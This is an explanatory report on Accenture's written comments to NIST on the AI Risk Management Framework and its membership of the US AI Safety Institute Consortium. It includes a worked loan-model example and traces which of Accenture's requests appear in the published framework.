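# Accenture's participation in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and NIST processes

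## NIST's AI framework and why a consulting company takes part

Accenture is one of the world's largest consulting companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. Accenture has sent NIST written comments on AI since 2019. In February 2024 it became an inaugural member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, in which outside organisations work with NIST on subjects such as AI testing. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. Accenture also uses NIST's AI guidance when it advises clients. The most important piece of that guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI.

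### How voluntary guidance comes to bind

NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring the AI RMF or keep an AI product off the market. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress told NIST to develop "a voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives no figure for how much risk is too much. Each organisation sets its own tolerance, within any limits imposed by law or its industry's regulators, and uses the framework to manage and document risk against that tolerance. So a company could follow the guidance closely and still run a system that a more cautious company would reject.

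Voluntary guidance can still bind in practice when a contract or statute turns its content into a duty. A customer can require use of the AI RMF in a contract, a government agency can make it a condition of a purchase, and a state legislature can give companies that follow it some protection from legal claims.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made the voluntary AI RMF compulsory for one department on one task. As NIST (2023) explained in a public notice that December, the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish a plan for promoting AI standards internationally, and work under that plan had to follow principles in the AI RMF. The order didn't require private companies to use the framework, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

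NIST's guidance can also gain force through what regulators and courts come to expect. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that a draft NIST document on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark when regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judge whether a company took enough care. This is a forecast from a law firm that advises companies on such matters, and the draft is a companion to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from the AI RMF. But the same reasoning applies to the AI RMF. If a system harms someone, a lawyer trying to show carelessness could point to the precautions a government agency had publicly listed.

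### What the framework contains

NIST defines risk in the usual way, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The aim is to make AI systems more trustworthy, and the list in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) has seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability: the system does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
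- security and resilience: it can withstand attacks and recover from upsets
- accountability and transparency: people can find out about the system, and somebody answers for it
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached a result and what the result means
- privacy: it protects personal information
- fairness: its makers and users keep harmful bias in check

NIST treats the first characteristic as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, since a system that doesn't do its job is no use, however private or explainable it is. Accountability and transparency relate to all the others. The characteristics can conflict, and NIST offers no formula for resolving this. It expects organisations to measure the trade-off and then decide.

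The working part of the framework is the Core, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and training. Map covers context, meaning what a particular system is for and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories, which are short statements of an outcome. Govern has six categories and nineteen subcategories, and Map has five and eighteen. One subcategory, Govern 1.6, is that the organisation has a mechanism for keeping an inventory of its AI systems.

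These are outcomes, and NIST publishes a companion, the Playbook, that suggests actions for achieving them in each subcategory. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" that anyone must complete, and invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST also encourages people to write profiles, which are versions of the framework adapted to one technology, sector or use. A NIST fact sheet gives hiring as an example of such a use, and also describes temporal profiles, in which an organisation sets out how it will move from its present way of managing AI risk to the one it wants.

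NIST expects some organisations to apply every subcategory of the AI RMF and others to pick a few. Two companies can both truthfully say they use the framework while doing very different amounts of work, so the claim alone is weak evidence of how much a company has done. To judge a company from outside, people need to know which outcomes it pursued and what records it can show.

### A bank's loan model, taken through the four functions

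Suppose a bank buys a model that reads loan applications and marks each one "approve," "reject," or "refer to a loan officer."

Under Govern, the bank decides who is accountable for the model before deploying it. It adds the model to its inventory, identifies which lending laws apply, trains the staff who will use the model and has a senior executive take responsibility for the risk. It also decides how to retire the model safely. Because the model comes from a vendor, the bank needs a plan in case the vendor's system fails.

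Under Map, the bank records the model's purpose, whom it affects and the likely consequences of a mistake. The bank might learn at this stage that the vendor trained the model mostly on people with salaries, while a third of the bank's own applicants are self-employed. NIST wants such knowledge limits documented, along with the arrangements for human oversight. After mapping, the bank should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

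Say it goes ahead. Under Measure, the bank tests the model in conditions close to those in which it will work, which means on its own past customers and not just on the vendor's. It takes old loans that borrowers repaid in full and checks how many of those borrowers the model would have turned away. It then needs something to compare the answer with. NIST's term for this is a human baseline: the performance of the people, or the manual process, that the AI would replace or assist. The bank can't simply look up its officers' record on these loans, because officers approved every one of them. So it has officers decide the same files again without knowing how the loans turned out. Suppose the results (also invented) are these:

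| Good borrowers turned away, per 100 | Loan officers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 6 |
| Self-employed applicants | 10 | 15 |

The model does better than the officers overall but worse for the self-employed. A bank that looked only at the top row would have missed this problem. The bank also can't measure whether the people it rejected in past years would have repaid. NIST advises documenting risks that can't be measured, so that people relying on the test know what is missing from it. NIST concedes that human baselines are difficult to systematise, since AI systems carry out tasks differently from people.

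Under Manage, the bank acts on the numbers. It could ask the vendor to recalibrate the model, send every self-employed applicant to a loan officer, or drop the model. The bank has to decide which of these is right, and whether a gap of five good borrowers in a hundred is tolerable, because the framework doesn't settle either question. It also has to keep checking the model once it is in use.

A real bank would also have to satisfy its supervisors. In autumn 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers AI in credit decisions. The OCC (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to technical sophistication. A simple program with authority to start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework is mainly about generative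 AI and AI agents, and an ordinary scoring model like the one in this example would come under the agency's separate principles on model risk. NIST anticipated overlaps like this and advises organizations to follow their sector's existing rules first and use the AI RMF to add to them.

### How NIST wrote it

NIST spent about eighteen months developing the framework and asked for outside comment at every stage. It began on July 29, 2021 with a request for information, a public notice inviting anyone to answer set questions in writing. NIST (2021) later extended the deadline to September 15. It held a first workshop on October 19–21. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), released on December 13, drew on the written answers and the workshop and gave early 2023 as the target for version 1.0.

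NIST released the first full draft of the framework on March 17, 2022, held a second workshop at the end of that month and took comments until April 29. It released a second draft later that year and discussed it at a third workshop on October 18–19, according to the timeline in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). Version 1.0 appeared on schedule on January 26, 2023, and the first complete Playbook followed on March 30.

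Accenture commented on both drafts. It is first in the alphabetical list in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which also includes Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and a rival consultancy, Booz Allen Hamilton. It also appears in NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, alongside civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The lists are good evidence that Accenture took part, but not that NIST adopted its suggestions, since NIST was free to ignore any comment and many organisations were asking for changes at once.

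Written comments, at least, are public, so anyone can compare what a company asked for with what NIST later published. In its December 2023 request for information, for example, NIST warned that every submission would become part of the public record and that it would not accept requests to keep material confidential.

### Where the framework stands in late 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but it is under revision. NIST always planned to revise it. It promised a review with formal outside input no later than 2028 and said it would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0.

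The first big addition to the AI RMF was a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. Executive Order 14110 had called for a companion document on this subject, and NIST asked the public for suggestions in December 2023. It published the Generative AI Profile on July 26, 2024. The order is no longer in force, but NIST still offers the profile on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page as a guide to risks specific to generative AI.

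The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 gave NIST several tasks. One, according to a note at the top of NIST's online copy of the framework, was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Some of the affected text is easy to find. The third category under Govern covers prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk, and the outcome of one subcategory under Map includes demographic diversity among the people involved. It is less clear whether the edit would affect the outcome on testing for fairness and bias, which the bank in the example relied on, or the one on the environmental impact of training models, because neither obviously refers to any of the three subjects.

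By early December 2026, NIST had not released the revised version. It describes the revision as in progress on its website and will update the Playbook only after the framework. A company that builds its procedures on the AI RMF therefore knows the text will change, but the instruction to revise it concerns particular subjects and would leave the four functions in place.

NIST has started on another profile, for critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan on April 7. The profile is meant to address needs that are more pressing in a power station than in an office, including predictable behaviour, resistance to attack and systems that fail safely. Examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own and monitoring systems for industrial plants. A concept note comes before a draft, so this profile is at about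 the stage the AI RMF had reached in December 2021. NIST is inviting operators, vendors and others to join a "community of interest" and comment as the work goes on.

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for the technologies the government used to call artificial intelligence, and NIST is updating its communications to match. The new term does not refer to a more advanced class of system. NIST's main AI page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its name there.

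### Why a consulting company takes part

Accenture mostly helps clients deploy AI that other companies have made. In the loan example, it would be the adviser that the bank hires to run the tests, write the procedures and explain the results to the board. An adviser reads a standard differently from a company that trains models.

NIST notes that a developer and a deployer may measure risk differently, and that the developer may not be open about its methods. The deployer may also not notice that its own use of a model carries risks the developer never considered. An adviser such as Accenture faces both problems, because it has to vouch for a system whose training it didn't see, in a setting the developer didn't have in mind. Accenture therefore probably cares about what developers must disclose, where the developer's responsibility ends and the client's begins, and whether an ordinary company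 has the staff to do what NIST suggests. It probably also favours guidance that works in many industries, because it has clients in many industries.

Accenture also has a commercial interest in the framework. NIST leaves most of the hard choices to each organisation, and organisations that want help with them hire consultants. Wide use of such a flexible framework is therefore probably good for Accenture's business, even if the company had no influence on the text. This is an inference from the kind of work Accenture does, and it doesn't make the company's advice wrong. NIST said in version 1.0 that lessons from using the framework would inform later updates. A company that has put AI into many different workplaces is likely to know where the guidance fails, but its commercial interest also gives it a reason to prefer some fixes over others.

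## What Accenture asked NIST for and what NIST published

Accenture began commenting to NIST in 2019, when the agency was planning how the federal government should take part in AI standards. Most of its later comments concern the AI RMF, and several requests recur from letter to letter. For some of these requests, the successive drafts show what NIST did next.

### The early letters

Accenture's *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan*, which came first, was partly a sales document that described the company's AI platform at length, including its nearly 250 applications. On standards, Accenture advised that technical measurements aren't enough. A test can show that a system treats two groups differently, but people still have to judge whether the difference is unfair, because fairness has no single definition. Accenture also called transparency necessary but insufficient, since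 people harmed by an algorithm need some way to act against the harm.

NIST then drafted its plan and conceded that it wasn't clear how to include ethical considerations in AI standards. In Accenture's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019), dated July 1, Adelina Cooke proposed a separate stream of work on non-technical measures, with help from the National Science Foundation. Such measures might require an organisation to explain why it chose a particular data set and whether the data are reliable for the population it serves.

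Jinsook Han, Accenture's chief strategy officer, and Fernando Lucini, its chief data scientist, signed Accenture's *Memorandum Regarding NIST's Draft Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum is undated, but they addressed it to Walter Copan, who was no longer NIST's director by September 2021. NIST had proposed four principles for AI systems that explain their outputs. Accenture wanted NIST to rename one of them, "Explanation Accuracy," as "Explanation Quality," because most research in the field deals with the quality of explanations. It also thought NIST was wrong to require explanations from every system. Accenture thought a lender should be able to say why its system turned down a mortgage, but a music app needn't justify a song recommendation.

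### What Accenture kept asking for

Accenture's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021) responded to NIST's first request for information on the AI RMF. Paul Daugherty, then chief technology officer, signed it on September 14, 2021. Teresa Tung, a senior technologist in Accenture's cloud business, signed the company's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Initial Draft* (2022) on April 29. Daugherty signed its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Second Draft* (2022) on August 29, eleven days after NIST released the draft. Accenture also replied to NIST's concept paper between the first and last of these responses.

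Accenture repeatedly asked for risk triage, which means sorting AI uses into lower and higher risk early on so that each gets suitable checks. In 2021 it suggested that organisations ask how many people a use could affect and how long the effects would last. Those questions alone would miss a system that does grave harm to a few people. In 2022 Accenture also recommended "materiality," an idea from financial services that combines how likely an outcome is with how badly it could alter somebody's life or livelihood. Version 1.0 of the AI RMF gives similar advice. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the online text of one part of the framework, says the highest risks call for the most urgent attention and suggests giving higher initial priority to systems trained on sensitive personal data, but it leaves the sorting to each organisation.

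In April 2022 Accenture also asked NIST for a practical companion to the framework, including source code, checklists, workshop templates and case studies. It recommended as a model the work of Veritas, an industry group in Singapore. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, set up Veritas to turn its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in finance into methods that a bank could follow. The work let a bank decide which personal attributes to protect based on local norms, instead of a narrow list of protected classes. It also produced a checklist tied to the stages of designing and running a system. Accenture found this level of detail lacking in NIST's draft, and disclosed that it had helped with the Veritas work it was recommending.

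Accenture's requests about foreign rules grew more specific. In 2021 it asked NIST to harmonise its definitions with those already published, pointing out that the European Commission, Britain's data protection regulator and the US Congress had each defined AI-related terms. By August 2022 Accenture was asking for a side-by-side comparison of the framework with the draft EU AI Act, because its multinational clients would soon have to decide what to spend on complying with the Act. The framework's second draft already included a table matching NIST's vocabulary to the EU proposal's. The table would help someone translate a report from one vocabulary to the other, but it didn't compare what companies are expected to do under each document. NIST left it out of version 1.0, whose only tables set out the framework's four functions. However, NIST had invited outsiders to submit such comparisons,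 which it calls crosswalks, to an online resource centre.

In its April letter, Accenture also noted that NIST's first draft only briefly mentioned redress for people harmed by AI systems. It asked for documented procedures through which people could seek redress, perhaps under the Govern function, and for higher standards in employment and health care, where a decision can change a person's life. NIST's second draft had no separate outcome for redress under Govern, but it included "appeal and override" in an outcome under Manage, as part of the plan for monitoring a system after deployment. That outcome gives organisations a reason to build an appeals process, but little guidance on how quickly the process should work or what a successful appellant should get.

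### The human baseline

Accenture's most fully argued request was that NIST tell organisations to compare an AI system with the people or manual process it would replace. In its comments on explainable AI, Accenture complained that people too often judge AI systems against perfection. In 2021 it wrote that rejecting a biased model might even be unethical if the alternative performs worse.

In April 2022 Accenture gave the example of an AI system that reviews medical claims within hours and is right 90% of the time, while the current manual process may be right only 75% of the time. On 1,000 claims, the AI would make 100 errors and the manual process 250, so an insurer that rejected the AI because of its 10% error rate would be accepting 150 more errors. The figures are hypothetical, but the reasoning is sound within its limits, because keeping the manual process also harms people.

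The trouble is that the example counts every error as equal. A claims reviewer can go wrong by refusing a valid claim or by paying an invalid one. Suppose the errors divide as follows (the split is invented):

| Errors per 1,000 claims | Manual process | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 50 | 80 |
| Invalid claims paid | 200 | 20 |
| Total | 250 | 100 |

Accenture's totals haven't changed, and the AI still makes far fewer mistakes. But nearly all the improvement benefits the insurer, which saves money by no longer paying claims it doesn't owe. Thirty more patients have valid claims refused, and some might miss an operation as a result.

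It also matters whether mistakes can be corrected. Suppose that 40 of the 50 patients whom the clerks wrongly refused win on appeal, because a clerk can recheck the file and see what went wrong. Of the 80 whom the AI wrongly refused, only 20 win, because nobody can tell them what to contest. That leaves 10 patients without the money under the manual process and 60 under the AI. With a good appeals process, the AI could again be the better option, which is a reason to read Accenture's example together with its request for redress in the same letter.

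The errors may also fall unevenly. *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework*, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sent to NIST in September 2022, includes a medical example. If hospitals historically spent less on Black patients, a system that ranks patients by what similar patients cost in the past will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Doctors who follow the ranking then spend less on those patients again, and the next system trained on their records repeats the error. Human clerks can be prejudiced too, but a single model applies its mistake to every file it processes.

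The 90% may not measure the AI's accuracy. Suppose an insurer scores the AI by how often it agrees with past manual decisions, and a quarter of those decisions were wrong. On 1,000 approve-or-refuse decisions, an AI that agrees with the clerks 900 times could be right anywhere from 650 to 850 times, depending on whether its 100 disagreements fall on decisions the clerks got right or wrong. To measure accuracy, somebody has to review a sample of claims carefully and independently of both the clerks and the AI.

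Accenture also argued that putting a person in the loop can raise accuracy further. NIST was more cautious in its second draft, warning that organisations often leave unclear what the person is supposed to oversee, and that subject experts may not be able to supervise a system they did not help build.

None of this refutes the human baseline, and an insurer would be foolish not to make the comparison. But the comparison is only as good as the measures it includes, and an overall error rate is just one measure.

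### Did NIST take the advice?

In August 2022 Accenture applauded NIST for adopting "our suggestion to create a companion RMF Playbook." This is Accenture's own account, and the timing makes it hard to confirm. NIST had already announced a companion "Practice Guide" in its first draft in March 2022, and in April Accenture described the guide as soon to be released. If Accenture's suggestion prompted the guide, it must have come before the March draft. In September 2021 Accenture had asked NIST for example frameworks that companies could use to set up their own risk processes, which is close to the idea of a Playbook but isn't a proposal for one. It later described its reply to the concept paper as a call for actionable guidance. Either submission might have helped to persuade NIST, but practical guidance is an obvious request to make of a standards agency, and other organisations probably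 made it too.

The evidence is better on the human baseline. Accenture asked for it in April 2022. In the August draft, NIST told organisations to understand an AI system's expected benefits and costs "compared with the status quo," but did not mention human baselines in its discussion of the difficulties of measuring risk. Accenture repeated its request, writing that "one key piece is missing" and describing AI as "augmenting or replacing" human activity. In January 2023, NIST published version 1.0 with a new paragraph, headed "Human baseline," on systems that are "intended to augment or replace human activity," the same verbs Accenture had used.

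The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for technology companies, also made the same request in its letter on the second draft. ITI called for a "human-baseline approach" that "sets the bar against human legacy systems." Accenture's April letter, written before the second draft existed, used nearly the same words. ITI marked several of its other requests as repeats from earlier rounds, but not this one. The wording probably passed from Accenture to ITI, although both may have drawn on a common text.

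Other changes in the same part of the framework match requests in ITI's letter. ITI asked NIST to acknowledge the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods," to say that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it a high one, and to distinguish systems that affect people from systems that don't. NIST did all three in version 1.0, using the quoted phrase word for word, and Accenture hadn't asked for any of them. Whoever revised these pages very likely had ITI's letter, or another letter with the same wording. So Accenture's argument may have reached NIST twice, under its own name and under the trade group's, which is a reason not to count the two letters as independent support.

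NIST may not have needed much persuading. Its draft on explainable AI already had a section on humans as a comparison group, which Accenture had praised. In 2023, NIST included the comparison in the AI RMF, but only as one of the challenges of measuring risk. Accenture had wanted human performance to be the standard that an AI system must meet, but NIST never said that a system is good enough if it outperforms people.

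NIST declined to recommend thresholds for benchmarks, which Accenture had requested in April, arguing that concepts such as accuracy and bias are never absolute. That argument is a poor reason for federal thresholds, since a threshold suited to screening job applicants might not work for screening tumours. In the second draft, NIST said that people must use judgment to choose both the metrics and the precise threshold values. ITI complained that the draft still lacked criteria to help companies set thresholds. Version 1.0 still left risk tolerance to each organisation.

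It is harder to judge how far NIST met the requests for profiles. Accenture named seven subjects for NIST to start with, including lending, health and content moderation. ITI named six, all of which closely match subjects on Accenture's list. Neither list included generative AI, the subject of the profile that NIST published in 2024. Elsewhere in its letter, though, Accenture had warned that large language models and image generators might need supplementary guidance. The warning showed good judgement, coming three months before the release of ChatGPT, but NIST wrote the profile because an executive order required it. In margin comments on the second draft, sent to NIST, a reviewer at Avanade, a joint venture of Accenture and Microsoft, doubted that profiles would help much, given how different organisations are.

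### Whether to use AI at all

Accenture and the ACLU both commented on a sentence in the draft Playbook, but only Accenture objected to it. NIST's suggested actions for the first outcome under Map included designing AI systems "after non-AI solutions are considered." Accenture feared that readers would think they had to rule out every other approach before considering AI. It thought the advice might push organisations towards manual solutions in all situations, which it doubted NIST intended.

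The ACLU supported the sentence and asked NIST to apply its advice throughout a system's life, so that an organisation would keep a record of the alternatives and continue to check whether one of them had become the better choice. In the ACLU's hypothetical example, an agency spends millions building a system to catch fraudulent claims for public benefits, spends millions more auditing it, and then has to compensate people whom it wrongly cut off. The agency might have spent less without the system, even if it had paid out more in benefits. The ACLU therefore wanted NIST to treat shutting down an AI system as a routine decision and to publish case studies in which systems are shut down.

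The two positions are closer than they look. In its earlier comments on explainable AI, Accenture had told NIST to ask whether an AI system was needed at all and whom it would benefit. Its complaint in 2022 was about the order of events and the burden of proof. Both could have accepted a sentence advising organisations to compare AI and non-AI options before design and regularly afterwards. In the second draft of the framework itself, NIST already asked organisations to take "viable alternative systems, approaches, or methods" into account when managing risk.

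Accenture and the ACLU also both asked for redress. Accenture wanted documented procedures and timely remedies, while the ACLU wanted people to be able to opt out of algorithmic evaluation without penalty and to contest whether a system should be used at all. An insurer could meet Accenture's request with an adequate appeals process, but to meet the ACLU's it would have to keep a human process running for anyone who preferred it, which would reduce the savings that made the AI attractive.

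Accenture and the ACLU disagreed more deeply about voluntary guidance. Accenture supported voluntary standards because they leave room for innovation and can develop along with the technology. The ACLU thought it unrealistic to expect a company to abandon a tool it had paid for because a voluntary framework suggested it should. Accenture itself had described part of this problem in 2021, when it said that one of the greatest obstacles to managing AI risk was that companies had stronger incentives to adopt AI quickly than to manage the risk. NIST couldn't have settled the matter in the ACLU's favour, since Congress had asked it for a voluntary framework.

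Accenture submitted another comment in response to NIST's request for information on the agency's duties under Executive Order 14110. NIST lists it with the date February 2, 2024, the same date it gives for comments from ITI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Accenture joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium that month.

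## Membership of the AI Safety Institute Consortium

On February 8, 2024, six days after the date on that last comment, the Commerce Department announced the consortium with Accenture among its first members. Accenture's membership and letters are easy to confirm, but very little public evidence shows what it did as a member.

### An executive order and an open invitation

The consortium originated with Executive Order 14110, which directed NIST to develop the generative AI companion to the AI RMF, guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems. NIST (2023) said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" for this work. On November 1, 2023, the government announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and the next day NIST invited outside organisations to join a consortium attached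 to the institute.

NIST's formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), set out nine tasks. Most concerned testing, secure development and ways to authenticate digital content. The last task, which probably mattered most to an adviser like Accenture, was guidance on how the parties involved in an AI system, from its developer to its user, depend on one another.

By February more than 200 organisations had joined, including Accenture, which NIST listed as "Accenture LLP". Five other big advisory firms also joined: Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The leading American AI developers were members too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Other members included banks, universities, the New York Public Library, the technology trade group ITI, and civil rights groups, though not the ACLU.

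### What it took to get in

Applicants first sent a letter of interest, which had to describe the role they would play, the expertise they would bring, and any products, services, data or other technical capabilities they would use. NIST listed seventeen areas of expertise to choose from, including AI governance, psychometrics and "Responsible AI," which is also Accenture's name for its own practice. Members could also contribute models, data, infrastructure or meeting space. Accenture doesn't appear to have published its letter, so what it offered is unknown.

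Successful applicants then signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a member works with NIST. Members mainly contribute staff time. VentureBeat reported an annual fee of $1,000, which is negligible for a company of Accenture's size. If 290 members paid it, NIST would receive $290,000 a year, while a group of senators was asking for $10 million to set up the institute.

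NIST chose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), it received more than 600 letters by January 15, 2024, so most applicants weren't in the first cohort. Membership isn't a mark of distinction, because selection depended on the order of application. NIST could decline an applicant, and presumably declined some, but it published no standard of good AI practice that a member had to meet. A company with a careless AI programme that applied early could have got in ahead of a careful company that applied in January.

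Membership is therefore decent evidence that Accenture applied early and offered something NIST thought it could use. Accenture had probably also signed its agreement by the announcement, because it wasn't among the five organisations NIST listed as provisional members. None of this shows whether Accenture gives clients good advice on AI.

### The work, and Accenture's part in it

The consortium started with five areas of work: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does.

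The consortium's members, by then more than 290, first met in person in December 2024 at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work that members presented. The first was a voluntary reporting template to go with the Generative AI Profile, so that organisations could share data and analysis on their risks in a common form. The second concerned tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It covered the model's capabilities, who might misuse it and how, and how to design the evaluation. The third concerned safeguards for models offered as an online service, where the developer can still try to stop customers from misusing them.

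The reporting template is the closest of these to the practical material Accenture requested in 2022, so Accenture may have worked on it. This is a guess, because NIST did not say what any member contributed to any of the three.

There seems to be no public record of which working groups Accenture joined, whom it sent or what it contributed. Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium* listed it among the notable members but gave no further detail. Arnab Chakraborty, who became Accenture's first chief responsible AI officer in May 2024, is a plausible representative (Accenture, 2024). The company's announcement mentioned his involvement in a World Economic Forum alliance on AI governance and in a US Senate forum on AI, but nothing found so far connects him with the consortium's work.

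Booz Allen was more forthcoming than Accenture. It announced that it would initially support the groups on capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security, and bring expertise in national security, generative AI and attacks on machine-learning systems. This shows only what Booz Allen planned to do, but it lets a reader connect the firm with particular subjects, which isn't possible with Accenture.

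Accenture may have contributed a great deal or very little. The lack of public information about its work is weak evidence either way, because NIST has published so little about any member's work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That slightly overstates the case, because NIST did publish a short summary of the December 2024 meeting, but that is little documentation for a group of nearly 300 organisations.

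NIST must know more about Accenture's participation than it has published, because it requires each member's CRADA to name everyone who takes part on the member's behalf, even informally or briefly. If NIST published those names and the groups they joined, it would remove much of the uncertainty about Accenture.

### What members may say

The CRADA, which NIST amended in 2026, limits members to one prescribed public description of their role. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* allows a member to say that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium to establish a new science of measurement for AI, but requires it to add that NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products there or endorse them. NIST warns that "any further public statements should not be made" and promises "appropriate action" against members that go further. Members may repost NIST's announcements, and they may publish longer pieces,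 such as opinion articles, if NIST clears the drafts first.

It isn't clear whether the original agreement had the same clause. Booz Allen's announcement went well beyond the text that NIST now prescribes. The 2024 agreement may have been looser, or NIST may have cleared the announcement or not enforced a similar rule. At least one consulting firm named its working groups in public, so a ban on speaking doesn't fully explain why Accenture apparently never did.

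The limit is justified because without it, a software company could put "member of NIST's AI consortium" next to a product and let customers conclude that NIST had tested it. But the same rule makes honest claims hard to check. In a hypothetical case, a consultant tells a hospital that their firm helped write NIST's method for testing medical chatbots. The hospital finds only NIST's name on the document, and when it asks another member, that member can't discuss the matter publicly without clearance. The hospital would be in the same position if the consultant had made up the claim. Advertising the claim would break the agreement, but someone would have to notice first, and NIST is unlikely to hear about a remark made in a private sales meeting.

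All this is hard to reconcile with the consortium's main page, where NIST still describes the work as "open and transparent." The work may be open to the members, but the public learns much less from it than it did from the written comments on the AI RMF.

### From safety to standards and innovation

NIST had described the consortium as serving the priorities and tasks in Executive Order 14110, so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the consortium lost much of its stated purpose. It kept its legal basis because NIST had founded it under existing statutes, including the one that lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements, and the members' agreements didn't depend on the order alone.

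In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk (2026) describes CAISI as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, the most capable ones. BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* explains that the center's mission now stresses American leadership in standards, national security and innovation, though it still studies risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center also has separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give government researchers early access to models. Those agreements are between each developer and the government, so consortium membership wouldn't by itself have let Accenture test an unreleased model.

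After a quiet period for the consortium, NIST formally called for new applications on May 29, 2026, though it had expected to take them in 2025. At the same time, it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope to include innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. NIST based the new version on Trump's executive order of January 2025, the AI Action Plan and a 2020 statute (NIST, 2026).

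NIST also changed the areas of expertise it seeks from members. Its current joining page uses the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", and no longer lists AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming or socio-technical methods. NIST has added security vulnerabilities and kept governance, deployment, testing and workforce skills. Accenture could still apply under several of these headings, but it would have to describe its Responsible AI practice in other terms.

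The subjects have changed less than the vocabulary. Six task groups are to do the work:

- **Testing:** "zero drafts," or early versions of standards, on how to check that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use
- **Annotation:** tools for assessing risks and impacts, for use in a NIST evaluation programme called ARIA
- **Measurement methods:** gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI
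- **Bias and other limitations of generative AI:** a project with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, on problems such as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning
- **Documentation cards:** standard templates for describing data sets, models, systems and tests
- **Chemical and biological security:** a restart of the earlier group

So bias is still a subject, even though fairness is no longer on the list of skills. Documentation cards would help Accenture vouch for models it didn't train.

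The zero drafts show how hard it would be to trace one member's influence, even if everyone were free to talk. NIST collects suggestions, writes the draft and submits it to a private standards body as a NIST proposal, which it expects to change again during formal standardisation. A sentence Accenture suggested could pass through two organisations and several rounds of editing before a company had to follow it.

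NIST expected work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, but there is no clear public sign of whether it did. NIST updated the member list and the joining page on October 20, which shows that someone is running the consortium, but not that the task groups have met.

### Is Accenture still a member?

Existing members didn't have to reapply in 2026, but NIST said they must sign the amendment. Accenture is missing from the member list that NIST updated on October 20. The other advisory firms fared differently:

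| Firm | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Listed | Not listed |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Listed | Not listed |
| Deloitte | Listed | Listed |
| EY | Listed | Listed |
| KPMG | Listed | Appears only in brackets after Kaiser Foundation Health Plan |
| PwC | Listed | Listed |
| Infosys | Not listed | Listed |

Accenture may be missing from the list because it hasn't signed the amendment, but outsiders can't distinguish a refusal from delayed paperwork or a clerical error, and the strange KPMG entry suggests that such errors do happen. Accenture's agreement may also have lapsed earlier, since NIST sent the amendment only to original members whose CRADAs were still active. Bank of America, Visa, Databricks and Hugging Face have dropped off the list too. It has about 190 entries, although NIST's main page still gives a figure of more than 280 organisations.

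Accenture was an inaugural member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, but NIST's list is not enough evidence that it is a current member of the NIST AI Consortium.

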